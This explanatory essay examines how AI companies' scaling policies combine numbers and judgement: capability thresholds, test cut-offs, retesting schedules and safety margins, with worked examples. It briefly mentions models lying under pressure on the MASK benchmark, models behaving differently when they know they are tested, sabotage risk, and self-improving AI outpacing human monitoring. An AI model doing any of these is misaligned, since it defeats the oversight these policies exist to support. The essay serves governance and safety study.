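# Numbers and Judgement in AI Companies' Scaling Policies

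## What a scaling policy is and where numbers and judgement enter it

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company names the model abilities it would consider dangerous and states what protections it will have in place once a model has those abilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Writers also call these documents scaling policies. Companies have made their models more capable largely by scaling them up with more computing power and data, and the policies set conditions for scaling further. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.

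A scaling policy is built from conditional promises, known in the field as if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before releasing it or training it further. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such conditions. A model with High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

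A promise of this form lets people who disagree about whether dangerous models will arrive next year or in twenty years agree on what a company should do when one arrives. It also lets the company put off paying for heavy protections until then. But it is hard to tell when the condition has been met. Nobody can see whether a model would help an amateur build a weapon just by looking at it, and nobody is going to let an amateur build one to find out. So companies test for things they can measure, and then someone has to decide what the results mean.

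### The basic terms

A threat model describes how the harm would come about: who would act, what they lack now, and what the model would supply. Companies derive their capability thresholds from these descriptions. Google, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for one of those paths. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2) starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back through scenarios to the abilities that would enable them, with separate scenarios for high-skill and low-skill attackers.

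The capability threshold is usually a sentence or two of prose. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) said a model would reach the High level for biological and similar weapons if it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat. That definition contains no test score, so a reader can understand it without knowing how to check whether a model meets it.

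Companies use capability evaluations to test what a model can do. An evaluation might be a set of exam questions, a simulated computer network to break into, or a trial that compares people working with the model to people working without it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Trying to bring it out, through better prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. In 2023, OpenAI committed to testing the "worst known case", including versions of a model that it had trained further for the particular misuse and left without any protections. Google adds scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, so that its tests also cover the systems that people are likely to build with the model later.

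In practice, testing has sometimes fallen short. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic conceded that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low, which is a judgement about what better testing would have found.

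Safeguards are the protections on the "then" side. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft. These matter a good deal because, as Google notes, someone who has the weights may be able to remove the other protections. Other safeguards limit what users can get from a model that the company runs itself. To do this, companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen prompts and answers with smaller models called classifiers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse.

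The remaining term, effective compute, helps developers decide when to test again. It measures the computation that goes into a training run, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. A run with one and a half times the computation and algorithms one and a half times as efficient has 2.25 times the effective compute. OpenAI promised in 2023 to repeat its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's early policy set a more ambitious sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to leave room between a warning and the danger. In the October 2024 entry, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not predict that far ahead with confidence with its techniques, and had relied on observation and rough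 predictions.

### Where the policies came from

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the general scheme in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic released version 1.0 of its policy on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI, calls it the first such framework from any company. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each of which paired a level of capability with required protections. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta framework that rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and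 would continue to develop only those that scored high or below. It described its estimates of where the levels lay as speculative.

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. By early 2026 Williams and Freund could count eleven companies that had followed Anthropic, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the frameworks for their own rules. The documents have not stood still, either. Anthropic issued seven new versions between October 2024 and May 2026, and in the largest rewrite, in February 2026, it dropped the pause commitment. OpenAI cut its four levels to two in April 2025 and moved persuasion out of the framework altogether. A claim about what "the policy" requires is therefore not worth much without a version and a date. As of December 2026, the latest confirmed versions at five large developers are these:

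| Company | Framework | Version and date | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Update of 15 April 2025 | Rewrite under way since August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Further changes by September 2026 |
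| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, no date on the title page | Successor to the Frontier AI Framework |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | A later edition may have replaced it |

The OpenAI and Google rows need explanation. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was coming. Two weeks later OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but that post still links to the April 2025 text. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, described new "tracked" tiers below Google's existing thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has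 a "TCL" assessment, presumably for the new tier, next to the one for the older threshold. Google is evidently now using a later text than version 3.0.

### One threshold, from threat model to response

Although their terms differ, most frameworks follow the same five steps: a threat model, a threshold stated in words, indicators, a determination and a response. Anthropic's threshold for AI research went through all five, and the company declared in November 2026 that the threshold had been met.

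The threat model is that AI could do a growing share of the research that produces its successors, so that abilities improve faster than people can test and supervise them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports warnings that self-improving systems could become difficult to monitor and control. Google's framework includes a similar concern, that models' research ability could weaken society's capacity to manage every other risk from AI. This step rests entirely on judgement, because nobody has a measured rate for a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. People who think research will run into other bottlenecks can reasonably find the scenario less worrying.

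At the second step, the wording of the threshold does include a number. In version 3.0, Anthropic drew the line at the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". When it issued version 3.1 in April 2026, Anthropic explained that readers could have taken this to mean doubling the progress of AI capabilities in aggregate or doubling the productivity of researchers, and said that it meant the former. The two can easily differ, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for the computers to finish an experiment. Someone therefore had to decide what was being doubled before anyone could measure it, and "AI progress" has no natural unit.

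The indicator used here in place of the missing unit is a capability index, a single score per model that analysts compute from many benchmarks (standard tests). The research group Epoch AI maintains a public one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR spent eleven weeks investigating research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the index had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

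Without this number, the argument would be about impressions, but the number doesn't settle the matter. The central estimate would not have triggered a rule set at exactly 2.0, though the interval leaves plenty of room for the true value to be on either side. The estimate also uses the rate before October 2025 as its baseline, whereas the threshold refers to progress between 2018 and 2024. And an index can rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, so METR needed other evidence to conclude that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic had it withhold from publication was open to several plausible interpretations.

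Other companies also treat indicators as a reason to evaluate a model more closely. Google attaches "alert thresholds" to its early-warning tests, and a model that reaches one gets a closer assessment, with outside experts if necessary, before Google decides on a response. For AI research, Google can base the alert on information about its own rate of progress instead of test scores. Google reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience should be a fair guide to what the models can do. Meta also uses performance on relevant abilities to trigger further evaluation, and does not apply a fixed set of tests to every model.

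The determination is the formal decision that a model has or hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced its determination on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, in the technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. That seems right, but it also means the determination rested on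 a forecast that no test of an existing model could have confirmed.

Companies have used judgement at this step before, and they say so openly. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older research threshold, but acknowledged that a confident answer required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Google also acknowledges "some level of subjective analysis" in its framework.

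In the original if-then design, the response to a determination was the firm part, because the company had written down the required protections in advance. Anthropic's current design is looser for AI research. According to Williams and Freund, crossing the AI research threshold in version 3.0 commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. A more demanding response, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, appears only as a recommendation to the whole industry. People at the company therefore have to judge both whether a response is due and what it should be.

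On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The commitments that Williams and Freund list include no waiting period. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

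## The kinds of number in the frameworks and what each is for

The numbers in Anthropic's case served different purposes. METR's growth estimate was evidence, the doubling was part of Anthropic's definition of its threshold, and the 14-day wait was a promise about what the company would do next.

Most numbers in the frameworks serve one of four purposes. A company can choose a test score at which its staff should look at a model more closely. It can include a quantity in the definition of a capability threshold, so that people know what they are looking for. It can fix how much computation, or how many months, may go by before it tests again. Or it can set a limit that settles whether it may release a model, with no further judgement. Companies tend to call all of these "thresholds", which is confusing because their consequences differ a good deal. When a model passes a test cut-off, the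 company has more work to do, whereas releasing a model that fails the release limit breaks the company's own policy.

### Test scores that call for a closer look

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) describes testing in two stages. Automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, measure how well a model does on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI picked beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The other stage, the deep dive, is slower and needs people. It can include attempts by experts to draw harmful help out of the model, laboratory biology studies, and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI adopted this arrangement because it was releasing better models more often. The automated tests can keep up with the releases, and periodic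 deep dives check whether their results are right.

A score above an indicative threshold does not oblige OpenAI to add safeguards, but it seems to prevent the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, from clearing a model on automated tests alone. Staff report the scores to the group, along with anything that affects how to read them. If all the scores are below their thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If some are above, the group can ask for a deep dive or decide on the evidence it already has. OpenAI says that a determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

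It makes sense to keep the consequence this mild, because a company can then set a low cut-off for alarms. OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision (the share of alarms that are real) and high recall (the share of real cases that set off an alarm). With a proxy that takes little effort to run, a company usually has to trade one for the other, since a lower cut-off misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones. The extra false alarms are acceptable if each takes only some expert time. If every alarm held up a release, people in the company would soon want a higher cut-off.

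A model that scores below a threshold may still be capable of exceeding it. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of testing is to find the upper bound. A company can estimate the upper bound by adding a safety margin to its results, to allow for what better elicitation would have found, but OpenAI mentions no such margin. The objection seems fair, though OpenAI may have built a margin into the indicative thresholds themselves. Readers can't check this because the framework doesn't give the thresholds' values.

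In version 3.0 of its framework, dated 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a capability threshold before the next risk assessment. Where to set an alert therefore depends on how fast models are improving and how long Google will wait before assessing them again. Google says it may test more often or move the alert if the pace of progress has made its safety margin too thin. An alert leads to a response plan, but if the model is still far from the capability threshold, the plan may consist only of further testing. Google does not publish values for its alerts in the framework.

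METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, has companies publish two scores for each danger. The "early warning threshold" is a score below which the company feels confident that its model lacks the dangerous capability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the company's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. Suppose a company sets these at 30% and 60% on some test. A model that scores 20% is probably safe and one that scores 65% probably isn't, but a score of 45% is inconclusive. When a company publishes only one number, readers tend to take every score above it as a sign of danger, though often it means only that the company no longer has evidence that the model is safe.

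Anthropic dropped pre-set tests in October 2024. According to the change log in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025 until the rewrite of February 2026, fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one in advance. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below every capability threshold, using test results as part of the argument. This was more flexible and probably improved assessments, but outsiders could no longer tell from the policy which results would count against a model. Anthropic said it would describe such results in separate updates where possible.

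### Numbers inside a threshold's definition

OpenAI's definition of the Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a number. A model reaches the level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it can bring about a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" (wall-clock time is elapsed time) and keep this up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to its model o3 as an example of a generation, and 4 weeks as an example of the faster pace. Together, these examples imply that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

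Once a model reaches the level that this fraction helps define, OpenAI's instruction is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The instruction appears in a column of "guidelines", although OpenAI writes elsewhere in the document that Critical capabilities require safeguards during development. No test produces the fraction. OpenAI has to decide which two models are a generation apart, and it also names the models and chooses their release dates. The elapsed time can also shrink for reasons other than a model's capabilities, such as a large purchase of computers.

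OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator, meaning that it shows up after the fact. If a new generation arrived every four weeks and "several months" meant three, the company would have gone through about three generations before the speed-up met OpenAI's definition. The superhuman agent is meant to be the leading indicator, which gives warning in time, but OpenAI has put no number on it.

Anthropic's highest AI research threshold in version 2.2 was similar, at two years of average progress in one year, which the company translated into roughly a thousandfold growth in effective compute. In one cybersecurity scenario in version 2 of Meta's framework, AI finds and exploits, at significantly less cost or time, weaknesses in popular software that would take teams of human experts "one month or more, on average, to find". The month describes the difficulty of the task, not the speed of the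 model. To apply it, Meta has to estimate how long experts would have taken on a task they didn't do.

More often, the number in a definition is a date. OpenAI defines its High level for biological and chemical weapons by comparing what a novice could do with the model to what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021. In version 2.2, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 for its comparison, and assumed a would-be attacker with funding and up to a year to spend but no specialised expertise. A fixed date helps a company notice a danger that builds up gradually. If it compared each model only with whatever was available the month before, every step would look small, even though the steps could add up to a large danger. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and says it included the date to make the concept clear.

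Sometimes a framework omits the number that would matter most. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's description of its High level for biology mentions enabling novices but not how many. It could mean one novice in ten thousand or all of them, which are very different dangers. Two careful people could therefore look at the same laboratory study and disagree about whether the model had reached the High level.

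Numbers also define which harms a framework covers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's framework of 30 December 2025 (xAI, 2025) refers to a definition in California law, which starts at more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm when it removed persuasion from its framework, explaining that the risks did not fit its criteria.

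### Numbers that schedule the next test

Full testing takes weeks, so companies need a way to decide when a model has changed enough to require it. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It then needed a new assessment, which Anthropic hoped to finish within about a month. Other models needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, ordered it.

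Anthropic defined the fourfold figure by performance rather than by the computing power actually used. A pretrained model had four times the effective compute if it had improved on relevant tasks as much as the earlier model would have with four times the training computation. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and kept the right to replace the metric. It had no metric for improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompts and tools, so it set a time interval for those instead. The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic doubled it to six after finding that teams were spending their effort on testing often instead of testing well.

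By Anthropic's rough estimates, the two conditions would usually have been met at about the same time. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms added a further 2.8-fold. Combined, effective compute grew about 11.8-fold a year, or fourfold in a little under seven months. The compute condition would therefore have mattered mainly when a company was moving faster than the trend, which is also when waiting for the time condition would be most dangerous.

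Of the numbers in version 2.2, these came closest to binding the company without further argument, because they only required work. They also don't measure danger. The same fourfold growth matters more for a model just under a threshold than for one far below it. Anthropic allowed for this in a footnote that let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step if a model was only barely below the threshold. A sudden jump in one dangerous skill is harder to allow for, because it may hardly change an average over many tasks.

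METR uses the same two figures in its template, fourfold effective compute and six months. OpenAI set a stricter rule in 2023, when it promised to test at every doubling of effective compute. In version 2, it instead ties testing to releases and to significant changes in how people can use a model. It may also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest severe risk before release. Google assesses a new frontier model at its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, but it doesn't say how large an increase is material.

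In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises a full assessment at least once a year and says it may run smaller evaluations after events such as an updated model or a serious incident. If models improved at the pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, thirteen generations would appear between two annual assessments, and only the optional evaluations would cover them.

### Limits meant to decide by themselves

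xAI came closest to letting numbers decide about releases. In the December 2025 framework, xAI set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a system. For biology and chemistry the criterion was "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". xAI measured this on an internal set of harmless and restricted questions, which it had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For loss of control it was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Read literally, a model at or above either limit should not go out. But xAI introduced the document as an outline of thresholds that it "may utilize", a phrase that xAI (2025) had also used in the version of 20 August 2025. It is hard to say whether a limit with that introduction binds anyone.

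The answer rate tests how well safeguards such as refusals and filters hold, so a model could pass whether it knows a great deal about pathogens or nothing. Neither limit measures a dangerous capability. Testing safeguards is still useful, and OpenAI also says that it identifies an "efficacy threshold" for each one, though it doesn't publish the values. But one in twenty is not obviously a low rate. If every restricted question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked twenty of them would get at least one answer about 64% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse its rewordings too, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher for an attacker who has found a trick that works.

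The honesty limit is harder to justify. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 test cases would pass, and nobody has explained why a system would be under control at 49% but not at 50%. xAI itself warns that a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, which is a particular problem for a test of honesty.

The release of Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's programming model, shows how the limit worked in practice. xAI argued that the MASK results did not currently pose serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Its need for this argument suggests that the result was not comfortably within the limit. A critic replied in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit in the August framework had no exemption for particular uses. xAI's reasoning has some merit, since a coding tool may have fewer occasions to deceive people in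 conversation. But the critic also questioned how an account of losing control of AI could leave out programming agents, which can take actions on a computer. Either way, if a company considers a model's intended use before applying a limit, its decision depends on judgement as well as the number.

xAI has since removed the limits from the parts of its framework that deal with assessing and accepting risk. In December 2025 it still planned to add more thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Six months later, it instead described risk tiers and acceptance criteria with a "margin of security", and gave figures for neither. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which is close to OpenAI's wording. xAI may well keep numbers internally. It was also still measuring how often its models answer harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026),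 from April, reports these rates and claims that the model refuses almost all such requests in chat, even under attack. Readers can still see such results, but they can no longer compare them with a published limit.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, tied its early policy, the AGI Readiness Policy, to a score on a coding benchmark. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists it among the twelve policies that companies had published by March 2025. It is unclear whether Magic still uses the score as a trigger.

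METR's template gives a complete example of this sort of trigger. A company keeps to a light set of measures as long as its models score below every threshold on a list of benchmarks and have no special training on chemical or biological data. As soon as either condition fails, a heavier set takes effect without a committee's approval. METR leaves the thresholds blank but recommends setting those for dangerous subjects well below the scores of human experts and early-2024 models. For BioLP-bench, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, it gives 38.4% for the average expert and 33% for OpenAI's o1 as reference points.

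This automatic trigger is easier to defend than xAI's limits because it decides only when heavier measures begin. A company whose models are well behind those of early 2024 can reasonably assume that they are not yet dangerous, until they reach the trigger scores. The measures that follow include intensive testing, and halts if the company cannot show that its protections are in line with the model's capabilities, which people have to judge from the evidence. Once a company's models have passed the scores, it needs some other way to tell which of them are dangerous, because benchmarks set at the level of early 2024 cannot distinguish between them.

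### How few thresholds have a published number

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight companies' policies with the European Union's code of practice for AI, which calls for "clear and measurable thresholds". It found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. It judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds to be primarily qualitative, with one exception each, both concerning AI research. Google's and Meta's were entirely qualitative. xAI had two numerical limits, but the institute noted that xAI had not tied them to any specific threat scenario or safeguard.

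The thresholds themselves follow the same pattern. In the versions that the institute examined, Anthropic had four capability thresholds, OpenAI six and Google seven, including the two that Google calls exploratory levels for misalignment. Two of these seventeen name an amount of progress that would count as crossing: OpenAI's one-fifth and Anthropic's two years of progress in one. The count excludes baseline dates and a checkpoint in Anthropic's policy, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That checkpoint led to further testing and preparation, not directly to stronger safeguards.

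For readers outside the companies, the lack of links between thresholds and tests may matter more than the lack of numbers. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from thresholds to specific tests at Anthropic or OpenAI. A reader can find a benchmark score in a model's documentation and a capability threshold in the policy without knowing what score would have changed the company's decision. Later documents have not closed this gap. xAI has removed its figures, and Microsoft describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) as an outline of processes that can incorporate better evaluations as they mature.

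The table compares five companies by the numbers in their frameworks. Anthropic's current version, 3.3, keeps the threshold of doubled progress in different words.

| Company and version | Test cut-offs | Quantity in a threshold or scenario | When to assess again | Limit that decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 (14 May 2025, replaced February 2026) | None fixed in advance | Two years' progress in one | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | None |
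| OpenAI, 2 (15 April 2025) | Indicative thresholds, values not given | One-fifth of the time taken in 2024 | Before each covered release | None |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Alert thresholds, values not given | None | First release, then after material gains | None |
| Meta, 2 (undated) | Performance levels, values not given | One month of expert work, in one cyber scenario | With each new or substantially changed model | None in its risk thresholds |
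| xAI, 30 June 2026 | None given | None given | At least once a year | None given; the December 2025 version had two |

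## How a test cut-off is set and what a score shows

A company usually learns more from a score below a cut-off than from a score above it, because most tests cover only part of what a dangerous model would have to do. For instance, to help a beginner make a biological weapon, a model would need to know the science and be able to work out from the beginner's confused description what had gone wrong in the laboratory. The company can rule this danger out if the model fails an exam on the science, but a model that does well may still lack the second ability.

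The same logic applies to Google's policy, which defines a threshold as a minimum set of capabilities. A model that lacks any one of them is below the threshold, but a model could have one and still be on either side. Ruling out a model this way only works if the test covers a capability that a dangerous model must have. A company that tests for knowledge of one difficult technique may clear a dangerous model that knows an easier one.

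### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is over a capability threshold. Its test flags any model that scores at or above the cut-off. The test flags 95% of dangerous models, but also 40% of safe ones. These numbers are invented.

Among 1,000 models in the same position, 100 would be dangerous. The test would flag 95 of those and miss 5. It would also flag 360 of the 900 safe models and clear the other 540. About 1% of the models it clears (5 of 545) would therefore be dangerous, compared with about 21% of those it flags (95 of 455). The company can be fairly relaxed after a low score, but a model with a high score is still much more likely to be safe than dangerous.

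A dangerous model is 2.4 times as likely as a safe one to be flagged (95% against 40%), so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 2.4. A safe model is twelve times as likely as a dangerous one to score low (60% against 5%), so a low score divides the odds of danger by twelve.

The company can change these figures by moving the cut-off. The table keeps the 10% starting point and adds three more invented cases.

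| Invented case | Dangerous models it flags | Safe models it flags | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 95% | 40% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Lower cut-off | 99% | 60% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Higher cut-off | 50% | 2% | 5.4% | 74% |
| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

The higher cut-off brings the company much closer to ruling the danger in, but it misses half of the dangerous models. It also needs a test with scores that safe models almost never reach. An exam on the science has no such scores, because a model could get full marks and still be useless to a beginner. A trial in which beginners do the laboratory work might have them, but such trials are slow and expensive. It therefore makes sense to use cheap tests to rule dangers out and to keep the expensive ones for models that the cheap tests flag. METR's template, with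 one score for an early warning and another for a hazardous capability, in effect uses both a lower and a higher cut-off.

The inputs to this calculation are judgements too. Nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous on which to measure how many a test would catch, so a figure like the 95% has to come from an argument about how closely the test resembles the threat. The 10% is also a guess, and it should rise as models improve. If the company had started at 50%, a low score on the same test would have left a risk of nearly 8%.

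In its February 2026 determination on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold. It did not want to rely on subjective assessments alone, and when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

### What happens when a test saturates

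Models, including safe ones, generally get better at a test over time. A test is saturated when current models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In the last row of the table, the test flags 95% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 950, of which 95 are dangerous. A flagged model therefore has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is what the company believed before it ran the test.

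In this example a low score is worthless too, since 5 of the 50 models that get one are dangerous, the same 10% as before the test. A real saturated test might do slightly better. If it flagged 99% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, a low score would cut the risk to about 2%. The test could then still rule the danger out, but only 46 models in 1,000 would get a low score.

Raising the cut-off stops helping once models answer nearly every question correctly, as has happened with some biology tests. The company then needs a harder test or a different kind of evidence. A high score on the old test isn't in itself a sign of danger, though people sometimes read it as one because they remember when the cut-off still separated one model from another.

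### The safety margin

A company sets its cut-off below the level where the danger begins, and the distance between the two is the safety margin. Without that margin, the company would find out too late, because it tests only now and then and needs time after a bad result to finish the assessment and put safeguards in place.

Anthropic's first policy expressed this margin as a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A model that just reaches the cut-off should still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. How much of the buffer remains when a test first shows a model over the cut-off depends on how often the company tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set the interval at every fourfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, a model scores just under the cut-off at one test and is well over it by the next, when it has four times the effective compute. The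 remaining buffer is then a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy put the average growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024 at around 35-fold a year, the rate behind its thousandfold threshold. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 in only about six weeks. If a full assessment took the month that Anthropic hoped for, about two weeks would remain for everything else. The calculation also assumes that the test works every time. If it fails to flag the model at four times the effective compute, the next test comes at sixteen times, long after the model passed the danger point at six. Testing at every doubling would help a good deal, leaving a factor of three in the worst case.

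To turn a margin in compute into a cut-off in points, a company also has to know how fast scores rise with scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would score 70% on some test and that each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, or 13 points, so the company should set the cut-off at 57%. If scores then start to rise by 10 points per doubling, those 13 points cover only a 2.5-fold increase. If the company tests only at every fourfold increase, a model could go from a score below the cut-off to a dangerous one with no test in between.

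Anthropic's trouble with this step led to its October 2024 admission about the buffer in one domain, which it didn't name. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This argument is reasonable for a model far from the threshold. It doesn't help anyone set a cut-off, though, because that requires measuring how fast capabilities improve with scale, even if they improve smoothly.

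In the same entry, Anthropic admitted that it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Three days is a small part of a six-week margin, and the better elicitation probably mattered more than finishing on time.

Google DeepMind ties its "safety buffer" to its testing schedule. According to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company can assume that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the corresponding capability threshold either. Google thus treats one model's low score as evidence about models it hasn't built yet. It also tests outside the schedule when it detects a significant jump in capability.

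### The dispute over Anthropic's 50% score

People can disagree about what a cut-off means even when a company prints it in its policy. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy placed a model at AI Safety Level 3 if it showed early signs that it could replicate itself autonomously. The policy defined those signs as a 50% success rate on tasks in an appendix, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. But when Anthropic later published its test results for Claude 3 Opus, it called the 50% score a "yellow line", a warning that comes before the threshold.

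One critic accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own policy. The critic read the policy to mean that a model that scored 50% was a Level 3 model and that nobody had the discretion to decide otherwise. An Anthropic employee replied that the difference was in terminology. The employee said that staff used "yellow line" for the score past which they could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and that crossing it should trigger the next level's protections in any case.

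The policy's text partly supports each side. The main part includes a numerical definition, but the appendix calls the tests "warning sign evaluations" and presents its five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. The critic withdrew the accusation after another reader suggested that the threshold was 50% on tasks of that general kind, not on those five in particular. In its October 2024 entry, Anthropic admitted that the old policy could be read as requiring it to amend the document when it replaced the placeholder tasks. It thought that the new tasks made the test stronger.

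The answer made no difference at the time, because the model had not reached the threshold. But on either reading, the test's designers could have changed the result substantially while keeping the threshold at 50%. With five tasks, a model needs three successes to reach 50%, so a single task can decide the result. Anthropic also gave Claude 3 Opus credit for a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Under that rule, a model with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of getting credit. If Anthropic had required five successes in ten, the same model would almost never get credit.

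### An alert at Google DeepMind

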